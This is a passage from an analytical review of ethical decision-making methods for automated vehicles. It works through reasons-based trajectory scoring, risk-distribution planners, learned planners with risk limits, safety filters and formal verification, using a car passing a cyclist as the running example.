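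*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives the thresholds and uses the same functions to decide when a car should replan. The cyclist wants the car to stay at least 8 metres behind and tolerates 5 seconds of closer following. The driver becomes impatient after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the bicycle. These values draw on studies of cyclists and drivers.

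### The closest pass wins

The simulation adapts a real case in which a partly automated Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where passing was forbidden. The simulated road has two 3.5-metre lanes, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace. The driver loses 50 seconds of every minute spent following, compared with 30 when the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, so the case for overtaking is stronger than in the original example.

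Suryana and colleagues compared four trajectories: passing a cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is awkward because they describe the small-gap pass as having minimal clearance and limited concern for the cyclist, whom most experts had put first in the interviews.

This is partly because waiting lowers the driver's score much more than crossing the line lowers the policymaker's. Crossing the line by one metre lowers the policymaker's score to 0.82, while waiting ten seconds past the limit lowers the driver's to 0.14. To lower the policymaker's score that far, the car would have to be ten metres over the line, well off the other side of the road. At the far edge of the opposite lane, 3.5 metres over the line, the policymaker's score is still 0.50, whereas the driver's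 can fall almost to zero.

Although each person has the same weight, the scales are not equal. With the constant set to 0.2 for both metres and seconds, one metre over the line counts as much as one second of extra waiting. If the policymaker's constant were 2, one metre over the line would score 0.14. Suryana and colleagues say that the constants can be adjusted according to how quickly satisfaction should fall. They justify the exponential shape by citing psychological research on how people perceive probabilities, but this does not establish that 0.2 is the right value for a lane violation.

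A simplified calculation shows how averaging over time favours passing. Suppose a trajectory lasts 20 seconds and begins just as the driver and the cyclist both run out of patience. If the car stays just under 8 metres behind the cyclist, the driver and the cyclist each average about 0.25 and the policymaker averages 1, so the overall score is 0.50. If the car instead spends five seconds passing, one metre over the line and 3.5 metres from the cyclist, and is well clear for the other fifteen, the overall score is 0.89. Passing scores higher because everyone is satisfied for the last fifteen seconds, which outweighs the lower scores during the pass.

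Averaging also makes a dangerous moment look less serious in a longer trajectory. In this example, the cyclist's average for the pass is 0.81 over 20 seconds, but it would be 0.94 if the trajectory continued for another 40 seconds with the car well clear, even though the cyclist's experience of the pass would be the same. Suryana notes in the dissertation that the moments could be combined in other ways. Using the worst moment would remove this effect, but it would also ignore how long the car had followed.

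### Why more room does not help

The formulas also show why a closer pass can score better than a wider one. Suppose the cyclist rides 2.5 metres from the centre line, the safe distance is 8 metres, and the software measures distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the bicycle. While the car is alongside, the scores are as follows.

| Position of the car's centre | Distance from the cyclist | Policymaker | Cyclist's safety | Sum |
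|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 2.5 m | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 m over | 3.5 m | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| 2 m over | 4.5 m | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

Moving two metres to the left lowers the policymaker's score by 0.33 but raises the cyclist's by only 0.16. The cyclist would need more than twice the policymaker's weight before the widest pass scored higher than the closest one. The cyclist's gain is small because the 8-metre threshold makes sense for a car behind a bicycle but not for one beside it. The road is only 7 metres wide, so every pass counts as far too close, and the formula barely distinguishes a frightening pass from a considerate one.

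The comfort score makes this worse, because the longer the car has bothered the cyclist, the less the formula rewards it for passing at a safe distance. If the car has already followed too closely for 10 seconds, five more than the cyclist tolerates, comfort is down to 0.37. The cyclist's score is a product, so the two extra metres now add only 0.06 to it instead of 0.16.

No weights would select the middle position, because it would beat the closest pass only if the cyclist's weight were at least 2.46 times the policymaker's, and the widest pass only if that ratio were below 1.65. Weighted sums have the same problem with other compromises, and here it follows from the shape of the exponential curves. This may explain the results when Suryana and colleagues varied the weights. The small gap won when the driver had priority, the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker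 did, but they describe no weights for which the medium gap won outright. Between these regions, a small change in weights could switch the car abruptly from one manoeuvre to another. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) treat this sensitivity as a main finding in the published conference version, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*.

A fifth trajectory would have scored higher than all four. If the car followed 13 metres behind the cyclist, it would stay in its lane and outside both the cyclist's 8-metre limit and the driver's 12-metre limit. Under the formulas, everyone would be fully satisfied at every moment, and the total would be 1. Yet the driver would still be travelling at 5 km/h and would be just as late. The driver's function is supposed to represent the driver's reason, which is saving time, but it measures time spent close to a bicycle,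 which is a cause of frustration. A planner that searched for the highest score could therefore follow the cyclist for the whole trip.

### The balance factor

According to the theory of meaningful human control, a system should not ignore anyone whose reasons are relevant. The balance factor is meant to enforce this. With *n* people and an ideal weight w* for each of them, usually 1/*n*, the printed formula is

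B = (1 − √(Σᵢ(wᵢ − w*)²/*n*) / √(Σᵢ(w*)²)) × minᵢ(wᵢ/w*).

The first part falls as the weights move away from the ideal, and the second is zero if any person's weight is zero. B = 1 when all the weights are equal.

For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the paper gives B as 0.487, but its formula gives about 0.40. The first square root is 0.189 and the second is 0.577, so the first part of the formula is 1 − 0.189/0.577 = 0.673. The smallest weight is 0.6 times the ideal, and 0.673 × 0.6 is about 0.40. Leaving out the second square root gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487, so the published figure probably comes from a version of the formula without its denominator. Suryana's dissertation repeats both the formula and the figure.

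This discrepancy does not affect which trajectory is chosen. B depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. If one trajectory scores 0.8 and another 0.6, a factor of 0.40 reduces them to 0.32 and 0.24, and the first still scores higher. No positive value of B can reverse this order. Updating the balance function would therefore not help when changing the weights leaves the selected trajectory the same, although Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers may need to do so in that case.

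The factor lowers the scores of unbalanced weightings, which could deter designers who compare totals across different weights. If someone's weight is zero, every trajectory scores zero and the software has no basis for choosing one. A weight of 0.01 avoids this but still gives the person almost no influence on what the car does. Setting a minimum for the cyclist's own score, and rejecting any trajectory that falls below it, would protect the cyclist more effectively.

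### Exposing a conflict or resolving it

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. They do not say which weights are ethically right, or whether the weights should change with the situation. They also assume that the functions represent people's reasons correctly, which may not be true. For example, the policymaker's score falls gradually as the car moves further over the line, but a police officer might consider any crossing a violation. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, with one car and one cyclist, and have not asked real people whether the scores reflect their reasons.

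The weights could come from surveys. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* aims to define a function that evaluates a vehicle's actions using empirically based moral attributes. But survey weights would not correct a function that measures the wrong thing. For instance, giving the driver in the simulation more weight would not make the software register a delay 13 metres behind a bicycle.

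The highest-scoring trajectory breaks the law, but Suryana and colleagues say their framework "does not endorse such violations" and instead reveals tensions between following the rules and people's other concerns. They compare the case to a driver who mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. They also suggest that regulators could use the scores to examine a car's planned behaviour without seeing its source code, or work backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that could have produced it.

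This defence is reasonable when somebody looks at the three people's scores separately. An engineer who saw that a pass scored well for the driver and badly for the cyclist would know what to investigate. But the manoeuvre is selected by its total, which doesn't show that difference. Suryana's dissertation says that it uses the selection only for evaluation and comparison, but it also describes a planner that takes the trajectory with the highest total and sends it on to be driven. A car with that planner would act on the trade-off between metres and seconds without anyone having looked at it.

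## Dividing risk among road users

Suryana and colleagues score a manoeuvre by how far it satisfies each person. Other researchers estimate how much danger a manoeuvre puts each person in and try to divide that danger fairly.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk of severe injury. Moving left puts more of the risk on the car's passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car. The car will usually pass without hitting either, but its position still affects who is more likely to get hurt.

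Speed and following distance have similar effects. Suppose the car is following the cyclist at 25 km/h when the cyclist falls and stops almost at once. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, as in the crosswalk example, it needs about 7 metres to stop. From 13 metres back it stops in time, but from 5 metres back it hits the cyclist at about 19 km/h. Braking that hard also makes the car more likely to be hit from behind.

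Suppose that leaving a cyclist 20 centimetres less room when passing raises the chance of seriously injuring them by one in ten million. A fleet that passes a million cyclists a day would then seriously injure one more every ten days on average, even though almost every trip would end without an injury. Manufacturers might accept the added risk to cyclists if passing closer kept their passengers further from oncoming traffic, since Bonnefon and colleagues found that people prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

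*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to divide risk more fairly. For each candidate trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to each road user. It sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. From the best level available, it picks the candidate that minimizes its objective function. The article came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and the code is open source.

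### Estimating probability and harm

The planner calculates a person's risk at a given moment as *R* = *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability that they and the car will collide, and *H* is the harm they would suffer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To estimate *p*, a neural network predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second over the next two seconds. It uses the road user's recent movements, those of the people around them, and a map. Each prediction is a normal distribution centred on the most likely position, and the distribution is wider when the prediction is less certain. The planner adds up the probability that falls within the space the car would occupy at that moment.

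To estimate *H*, the planner first calculates how much the collision would change the person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. For example, suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who is riding the same way at 25 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by only 1.4 km/h.

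The planner converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records so that *H* is the probability of a serious injury. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They use separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, whereas Evans and colleagues' formula gave a passenger and a pedestrian almost the same score. The model leaves out age, gender and property damage.

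In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side also looked worse than those on the passenger's side, only because the driver's seat is more often occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues made the model symmetrical so that it would not undervalue the safety of front-seat passengers.

A trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value of *R* at any moment. Unlike Suryana and colleagues' averages, this measure doesn't make a dangerous moment look less serious in a longer trajectory. But it means that following a cyclist too closely for two seconds counts no more than doing so for a tenth of a second.

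### Five principles

Four of the planner's five principles are terms in its cost function. For *n* road users, they are:

- **Lowest total risk**, or the Bayes principle: J_B = Σ Rᵢ / n.
- **Equal treatment**: J_E is the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people.
- **Protection of the worst-off**, or maximin: J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1.
- **Responsibility**: J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ measures how responsible person i is for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

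The planner combines them as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

The last term, J_R, makes the risk to a responsible person count for less. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving it the same weight as J_B prevents the planner from trying to increase that person's risk. The formula in their preprint does not ensure this, because it divides J_B, but not J_R, by the number of road users, *n*. With five road users, each person's risk counts for 0.2 in J_B. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, that person's risk has a combined weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so increasing it lowers the total the planner minimizes unless the other terms outweigh this. Geisslinger's dissertation corrects the problem by dividing both terms by *n*, which makes the weight 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

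The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner can choose a trajectory above this limit only if every physically possible, collision-free alternative also exceeds the limit. In that case, the planner ignores delay and comfort until it finds a valid trajectory again.

Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although no rule about overtaking requires it to.

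This depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Geisslinger found that one second was too short to judge overtaking, and that looking more than two seconds ahead brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. But passing the cyclist at 50 km/h takes more than four seconds. In two seconds, the autonomous vehicle and an oncoming car at the same speed get only about 56 metres closer. If the oncoming car is 80 metres away when the autonomous vehicle pulls out, the planner would probably detect almost no risk until the vehicle was already in the opposite lane.

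### Three ways past the cyclist

Suppose the car can pass the cyclist in three ways, X, Y and Z. The risks below are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Larger risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

X has the lowest total risk, although the cyclist bears nearly all of it. Y is best for whoever is worst off. Z divides the risk equally but is worse than Y for both people, so the equality seems to benefit neither of them.

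Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In a more extreme example from Geisslinger's dissertation, the equality principle implies that it is better for two people to be certain to suffer the greatest possible harm than for one of them to face a 10% chance of slight harm. Geisslinger gives this as a reason not to rely on equality alone.

Combining the principles makes such choices less likely but does not rule them out. If the planner adds the average risk, the larger risk and the difference with equal weights, the totals are 9.75 for X, 6.5 for Y and 7 for Z, so it picks Y. If the difference has more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the others, the planner picks Z. Developers could prevent this by discarding any manoeuvre that is riskier for everyone than another available one.

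"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous, as Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. Choosing the lowest total risk also treats people equally in one sense, because it counts a unit of risk the same whoever bears it.

The table uses risk to determine who is worst off, but Geisslinger and colleagues' maximin term uses harm and ignores probability. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100 and the cyclist faces a 10% chance of a harm of 40 in manoeuvre X, a 5% chance of 60 in Y, and a 7% chance of 50 in Z. The cyclist's risks are still 4, 3 and 3.5. If the passenger's possible harm is never greater than the cyclist's, the maximin term favours X, where the cyclist's possible harm is lowest but the risk is highest.

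### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the autonomous vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and can't react to the car.

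Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risks were similar with both planners. However, the harm to other road users in actual crashes was about the same with both. The researchers attribute this mismatch partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

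Geisslinger's dissertation repeated the test with weights from a survey and also tried three of the principles separately. The table shows the total harm from crashes. Since *H* is a probability of serious injury, a total of 15 means roughly 15 serious injuries.

| Planner | Autonomous vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
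| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one. The ethical planner reduced total harm by only another 0.33, which is less than one serious injury, but it distributed the harm differently. Compared with the selfish planner, vulnerable road users suffered 1.91 less harm, the autonomous vehicle's occupants suffered 0.51 more, and other road users, mostly people in ordinary vehicles, suffered 1.07 more. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the autonomous vehicle, but the other road users bore about two-thirds of the extra harm.

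The ethical planner also performed much like the one that only minimised total risk. Maximin alone did badly, even for the vulnerable people one might expect it to protect, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening the limit to one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, where slowing down or stopping can cause crashes because other road users don't react. These scenarios are therefore a poor guide to where the limit should be on a real road. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, was planning road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

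### Choosing and weighting the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their criticism: the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

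The first objection seems right about maximin. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from Rawls, who used it to choose the basic rules of a society. Rawls imagined people making this choice without knowing their position in it and without any basis for estimating the probabilities. The planner applies maximin to a single manoeuvre, just after estimating the probabilities, so there is much less reason to ignore them.

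The principles can conflict, as X, Y and Z show. In some simulated scenarios, the trajectories chosen under different principles were on average more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. But conflict alone does not show that the principles are wrong. In medical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress's approach also relies on principles that can conflict, such as respecting patients' wishes and doing what is good for them. Critics such as Bernard Gert reply that a list of principles gives no method for settling these conflicts. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of that debate. A weighted sum provides a method, but someone has to justify the weights.

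Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, comes closest to a reply. It argues that the planner needs several principles because each leads to unacceptable choices if used alone. It rejects egoism and altruism because they depend on knowing which person one is, and random choice because it would be hard to justify driving a trajectory the planner had rated worse. Geisslinger concedes that choosing principles from the literature can't guarantee a complete set.

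To find the weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions. For each question, participants chose, as outsiders, between two options that gave two people different probabilities and amounts of harm. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5% for lowest total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles could explain all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

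This suggests that the principles describe many people's choices fairly well. But most participants were German, and most were men in their twenties. Geisslinger also points out that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus, because people may not accept weights that differ from their own.

The weights are also difficult to transfer to a car. The survey used large risks, such as a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, whereas the average risks in the simulation were between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The exponent γ has to shrink the maximin term to about the size of the simulated risks. If a typical risk is 0.00001 and the greatest harm is typically 0.3, γ has to be about 9.6. Doubling the harm then makes the maximin term more than 700 times larger. Survey participants did not choose this exponent, but it could affect the car's behaviour more than their weights do.

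### What other people expect the car to do

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may be able to predict that driver's path well, while the driver doesn't know the car is there. Their claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt is mistaken, because its harm model accounts for mass and for whether a person is inside a vehicle.

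Their own planner estimates two risks for each possible collision. The first combines the car's uncertainty about the other road user with the harm to the car's side, and the second combines that road user's uncertainty about the car with the harm to them. An egoistic version of the planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic version the second, and a collective version the average of the two. All three also optimise for efficient travel.

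Tolksdorf and colleagues compared these versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or highway driving. Models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic version, which does not use this setting, and three times with each of the other two, once per setting.

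The collective version reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The collective version's total risk was equal or lower in every comparison. The altruistic version had the highest total because it put so much risk on the car. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the other two versions waited for it to pass.

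The collective version did well on total risk, as expected, since that is what it minimises. The more useful finding is how much safer other people became for a modest increase in the car's own risk. But the simulated road users did not react to the car, and their uncertainty was an assumption.

The effect of that uncertainty also raises a question of fairness. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and slowed down to use a larger gap when it was higher. Such a car would probably be more cautious behind a cyclist who had not looked round, which seems considerate, but it might leave less room once the cyclist had looked back and seen it. Seeing the car lowers the risk of a collision, but the cyclist has not agreed to give up the extra space.

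### Learning under a risk limit

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) apply Geisslinger and colleagues' idea of risk to reinforcement learning. Their system, EthicAR, has two levels. A neural network chooses a target lateral position, a target speed and a duration for the manoeuvre. Conventional software then calculates a smooth path and controls the steering and speed.

During training, ordinary driving goals such as safety and efficiency determine the reward. A separate ethical cost combines the probability of collisions with the harm to everyone involved, including the car's occupants. If J(π) is the expected reward from a way of driving π, and D(π) is its expected ethical cost, the aim is to

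maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η,

where η is the limit. In practice, the training maximises J(π) − λ(D(π) − η) and raises the weight λ while the cost is above the limit. Developers therefore choose a limit on risk, and the training finds the weight. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so the training also replays them more often than ordinary ones.

Li and Okhrin trained and tested EthicAR on recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They report that it had lower ethical risk than the baseline methods while maintaining driving performance.

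A limit on expected cost protects individuals less than Geisslinger and colleagues' limit on each trajectory. If the average cost per trip must not exceed 2 units, a car could cause a cost of 1 on each of 99 trips and 100 on the next. Its average would be 1.99, within the limit, but anyone near the car on the last trip would have been in serious danger.

EthicAR also had better information about vulnerable people than a real car would. It used a neural network to predict how other vehicles would move, but for pedestrians and cyclists it used their actual recorded paths with random noise added. It calculates a detailed collision probability only if the most likely paths of the car and the other road user overlap. Passing very close to a cyclist might therefore add nothing to the ethical cost, unless the software adds a margin around both the car and the cyclist.

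### Errors, vulnerability and fault

Errors in these estimates can also make the division of risk unfair. In the X, Y, Z example, X has the lowest total risk, but Y's total is lower if the cyclist's true risk is more than 1.5 times the estimate in each case. A prediction model that consistently underestimated risks to cyclists would make the car pass them too closely, even if its developers had weighted everyone equally. Minimising the larger risk is less sensitive to this error, because it picks Y whether the cyclist's true risk is 0.6 or 6 times the estimate.

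Geisslinger's model accounts for uncertainty about how other road users will move, but not about whether the car has detected them or located them correctly. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk. The model also underestimates the probability of a collision on the road, because its predicted distributions extend beyond the road to places where a vehicle could not be. Developers should at least check whether these errors are larger for some types of road user than for others.

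There is a good case for counting physical vulnerability, because the same collision hurts a cyclist far more than someone in a car. It is harder to decide how detailed the estimate of vulnerability should be. Leaving out age avoids discrimination but makes the planner underestimate the harm to a frail pedestrian. The car could give everyone outside a vehicle the safety margin a frail person needs. The car would be somewhat slower, but it would not have to classify anyone by age.

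Using fault to divide risk is more controversial. Geisslinger and colleagues use a planner that works out where each road user could legally go, and treats people as responsible for potential collisions outside that area. They argue that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on others to do the same, and that counting fault could discourage pedestrians from deliberately stepping into the road. They also assign some responsibility to all motorists, because heavy vehicles create more danger.

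But a car has little information about why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. A driver who seems to be at fault may also have swerved to avoid somebody the car has not detected. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that discounting a rule-breaker's risk could look like a punishment, and say that the discount should matter only when the planner has to trade one person's risk against another's.

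The cost function adds risk to terms for delay and discomfort, so discounting a cyclist's risk also makes the car less likely to slow down for that cyclist. With a responsibility of 0.5, the total-risk term would count only half of the risk to a cyclist who had strayed across a lane marking, even if the car could avoid the danger by losing a few seconds. To match Geisslinger's stated aim, the planner would have to weigh the full risk against delay and discount it only when protecting the cyclist would endanger someone else.

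## Placing ethical checks in the vehicle's software

Developers who want a car to weigh the full risk to a cyclist against a passenger's delay have to decide where in the software to do this. They can add a term to the planner's cost function, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, or a filter that rejects finished trajectories. A third option is a supervisor that monitors the car's behaviour and requests a new trajectory from the planner when the current one serves somebody badly.

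Where the ethical check sits in the software affects how well it protects a cyclist whom the car could overtake. A cost term influences how every candidate trajectory is scored, but a large enough time saving can outweigh it. A filter can reject a close pass however much time it would save, but it can't make the car overtake. A supervisor can prompt the planner to reconsider waiting behind the cyclist, but the planner still has to find a better option.

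### Commentary, combination and approval

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle...*, designed an ethical reasoner to determine when a car should take control from a human driver. Its inputs are the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. At 60 mph, for example, the speed counts as half low-risk and half high-risk. One part of the reasoner assesses whether taking control would be right, another assesses whether it would be good, and a third combines the two answers.

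Narayanan describes three ways to connect such a reasoner to the software that controls the car. With zero coupling, the reasoner produces a commentary that engineers can study later but doesn't influence the driving. With parallel coupling, the car combines the reasoner's output with the controller's. With serial coupling, the controller's output passes to the reasoner, and the car can't act without ethical approval. Narayanan simulated only the reasoner, so the effects below follow from the designs rather than from an experiment.

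| Coupling | If the ethical part is slow | If it is wrong | If it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The car drives as before and the comment arrives late | Engineers may later correct the wrong thing | The record has a gap |
| Parallel | The car combines a current plan with a judgement about an earlier scene | The error may tip a close decision | The controller's own priorities decide |
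| Serial | The car needs something to do while it waits | The car carries out a bad plan or loses a good one | The car has no approved new plan |

Delay matters most with serial coupling. If the ethical check takes half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres before the check finishes. The car could keep following the cyclist and slow down if it were still behind, but halfway through an overtake it would be in the opposite lane, where stopping might be the most dangerous option. A serial design therefore needs a fallback trajectory that the software has already approved and keeps updating throughout the manoeuvre.

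The reasoner can also produce what looks like a moral judgment when none of its rules cover the case. Each of its first two parts has one rule for when all three readings are low-risk and another for when all three are high-risk. If the gap ahead is dangerously short but the speed is low, neither rule applies, and the output appears to default to 5.5. This is the midpoint of its 1-to-10 scale, which Narayanan treats as a grey state. The number alone doesn't show whether the moral reasons were evenly balanced or no rule applied. A car that used this output would need a separate signal for cases where no rule applies.

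An ethical check also adds little if it repeats what the controller has already calculated. The part of Narayanan's reasoner that assesses whether taking control would be good is meant to reflect the driver's autonomy, but according to the published parameters, it uses the same three readings as the other part and converts them to risk in the same way. None of its inputs represents what the driver wants.

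### A filter on a learned planner

A filter is a form of serial coupling. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that was built at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and used on a real car in downtown San Francisco. A neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposes a trajectory. The filter checks whether the car can physically follow it, whether it breaks certain traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to where other road users are likely to be.

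If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If not, the filter generates alternatives that stay aligned with the lane and either keep a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. The filter checks these too and uses the one closest to the network's original proposal.

In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision. Close calls fell from 74.5 to 45. But the car also became more passive, falling well behind the recorded human driver's speed and position 277 times per 1,000 miles, up from 214.

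The cyclist case shows why a filter tends to have this effect. The filter can make the car follow the cyclist instead of overtaking, but not the reverse, because none of its alternative plans leaves the lane. A plan to follow the cyclist for the whole trip would pass every check because it is legal and safe. Filters are therefore good at enforcing prohibitions, such as a ban on passing too closely, but bad at enforcing positive duties, such as keeping traffic moving.

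The prohibitions also have to be on the filter's list. The traffic rules that Vitelli and colleagues describe cover stop signs, red lights, right of way and leaving the drivable surface, but not solid centre lines, so the filter might let the car cross the double yellow line if the opposite lane were empty.

### Reactions, rules and principles

One advantage of a filter is that engineers can keep it small and explicit, which makes it easier to verify than a large neural network. How much they can verify depends on the kind of decision. Fisher and colleagues distinguish three layers:

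- The **reactions layer** handles low-level feedback control, such as keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance from the bicycle.
- The **rules layer** contains explicit rules for normal situations, such as not crossing a solid line.
- The **principles layer** contains more general principles, often with priorities, for unusual situations in which no rule fits or the car may have to break one. Their examples for cars include avoiding harm to humans where possible, and slowing down when the risk of collision seems high or perception is unreliable.

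This division differs from the moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels. Traffic law belongs to the rules layer and exceptions to it belong to the principles layer, so moral considerations appear in both. Fisher and colleagues note that the software need not have a separate component for each of the three layers.

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. One technique, model checking, explores every state the model can reach. It produces either a proof that the requirement always holds or a counterexample, a step-by-step route to a violation.

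Suppose the rules layer decides whether to overtake from four yes-or-no facts: whether there is a cyclist ahead, the line is solid, the opposite lane is clear, and an exception applies. A model checker can check all 16 combinations, and every sequence of them, to confirm that the car never crosses a solid line without an exception. Thousands of test drives might miss the one combination that causes a violation. But the model checker's proof would not show that the camera detected the line, or that the lane was clear when the software recorded it as clear.

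| Layer | What engineers can verify | What verification leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | In a mathematical model of the car, the controller remains stable or keeps a minimum gap | Whether real tyres, sensors and road users behave like the model |
| Rules | The decision software never breaks a formally stated rule | Whether the formal rule matches the law, and whether the software's information is correct |
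| Principles | The software always applies a stated order of priority | Whether the order is right, and whether the software recognises when to use it |

A requirement can also be met for the wrong reason. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that prevents conflicts by grounding every aircraft. A car that never moved would satisfy a rule against hitting cyclists. The requirements therefore also have to specify how much driving the car should do.

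Engineers can also check a system while it runs, which is called runtime verification. This covers only what happens on that drive. By the time a violation is detected in the car's actual movement, the harm may already have occurred, so checking planned trajectories is more useful for preventing collisions.

Fisher and colleagues considered existing techniques and regulations sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of self-driving cars. That seems optimistic for a car with a learned planner, which may have no explicit rules to verify. Developers can verify a filter around the planner's neural network, but they have to rely largely on behavioural tests for the network itself.

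The principles layer has received less attention. Researchers have formally verified ethical decisions for unmanned aircraft, using a simple ranking of outcomes, but in 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer. Tang and colleagues' later moral tests for unavoidable collisions are a step toward such testing.

It is also unclear when a car should move from rules to principles. When the car is behind the cyclist, a clear rule applies and nothing unexpected has happened, so software that used its principles only when no rule applied would stay behind for the whole trip. For the car to consider an exception, some component would have to classify a long delay as unusual.

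### A supervisor that asks for a new plan

Suryana and colleagues designed a system that could carry out ethical checks within the vehicle's software. It has a path planner, a controller and a supervisor that evaluates the car's behaviour against human reasons.

The planner builds possible paths from short, precomputed segments and uses a search method called A* to find the cheapest route to the goal. The cost of a path is

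J_path = w₁J_length + w₂J_smoothness + w₃J_clearance + w₄J_rule.

The four terms penalise long paths, rough paths, paths close to obstacles and paths through areas that traffic rules prohibit. In normal driving *w*₄ is large, so the search avoids the opposite lane much as it avoids an obstacle.

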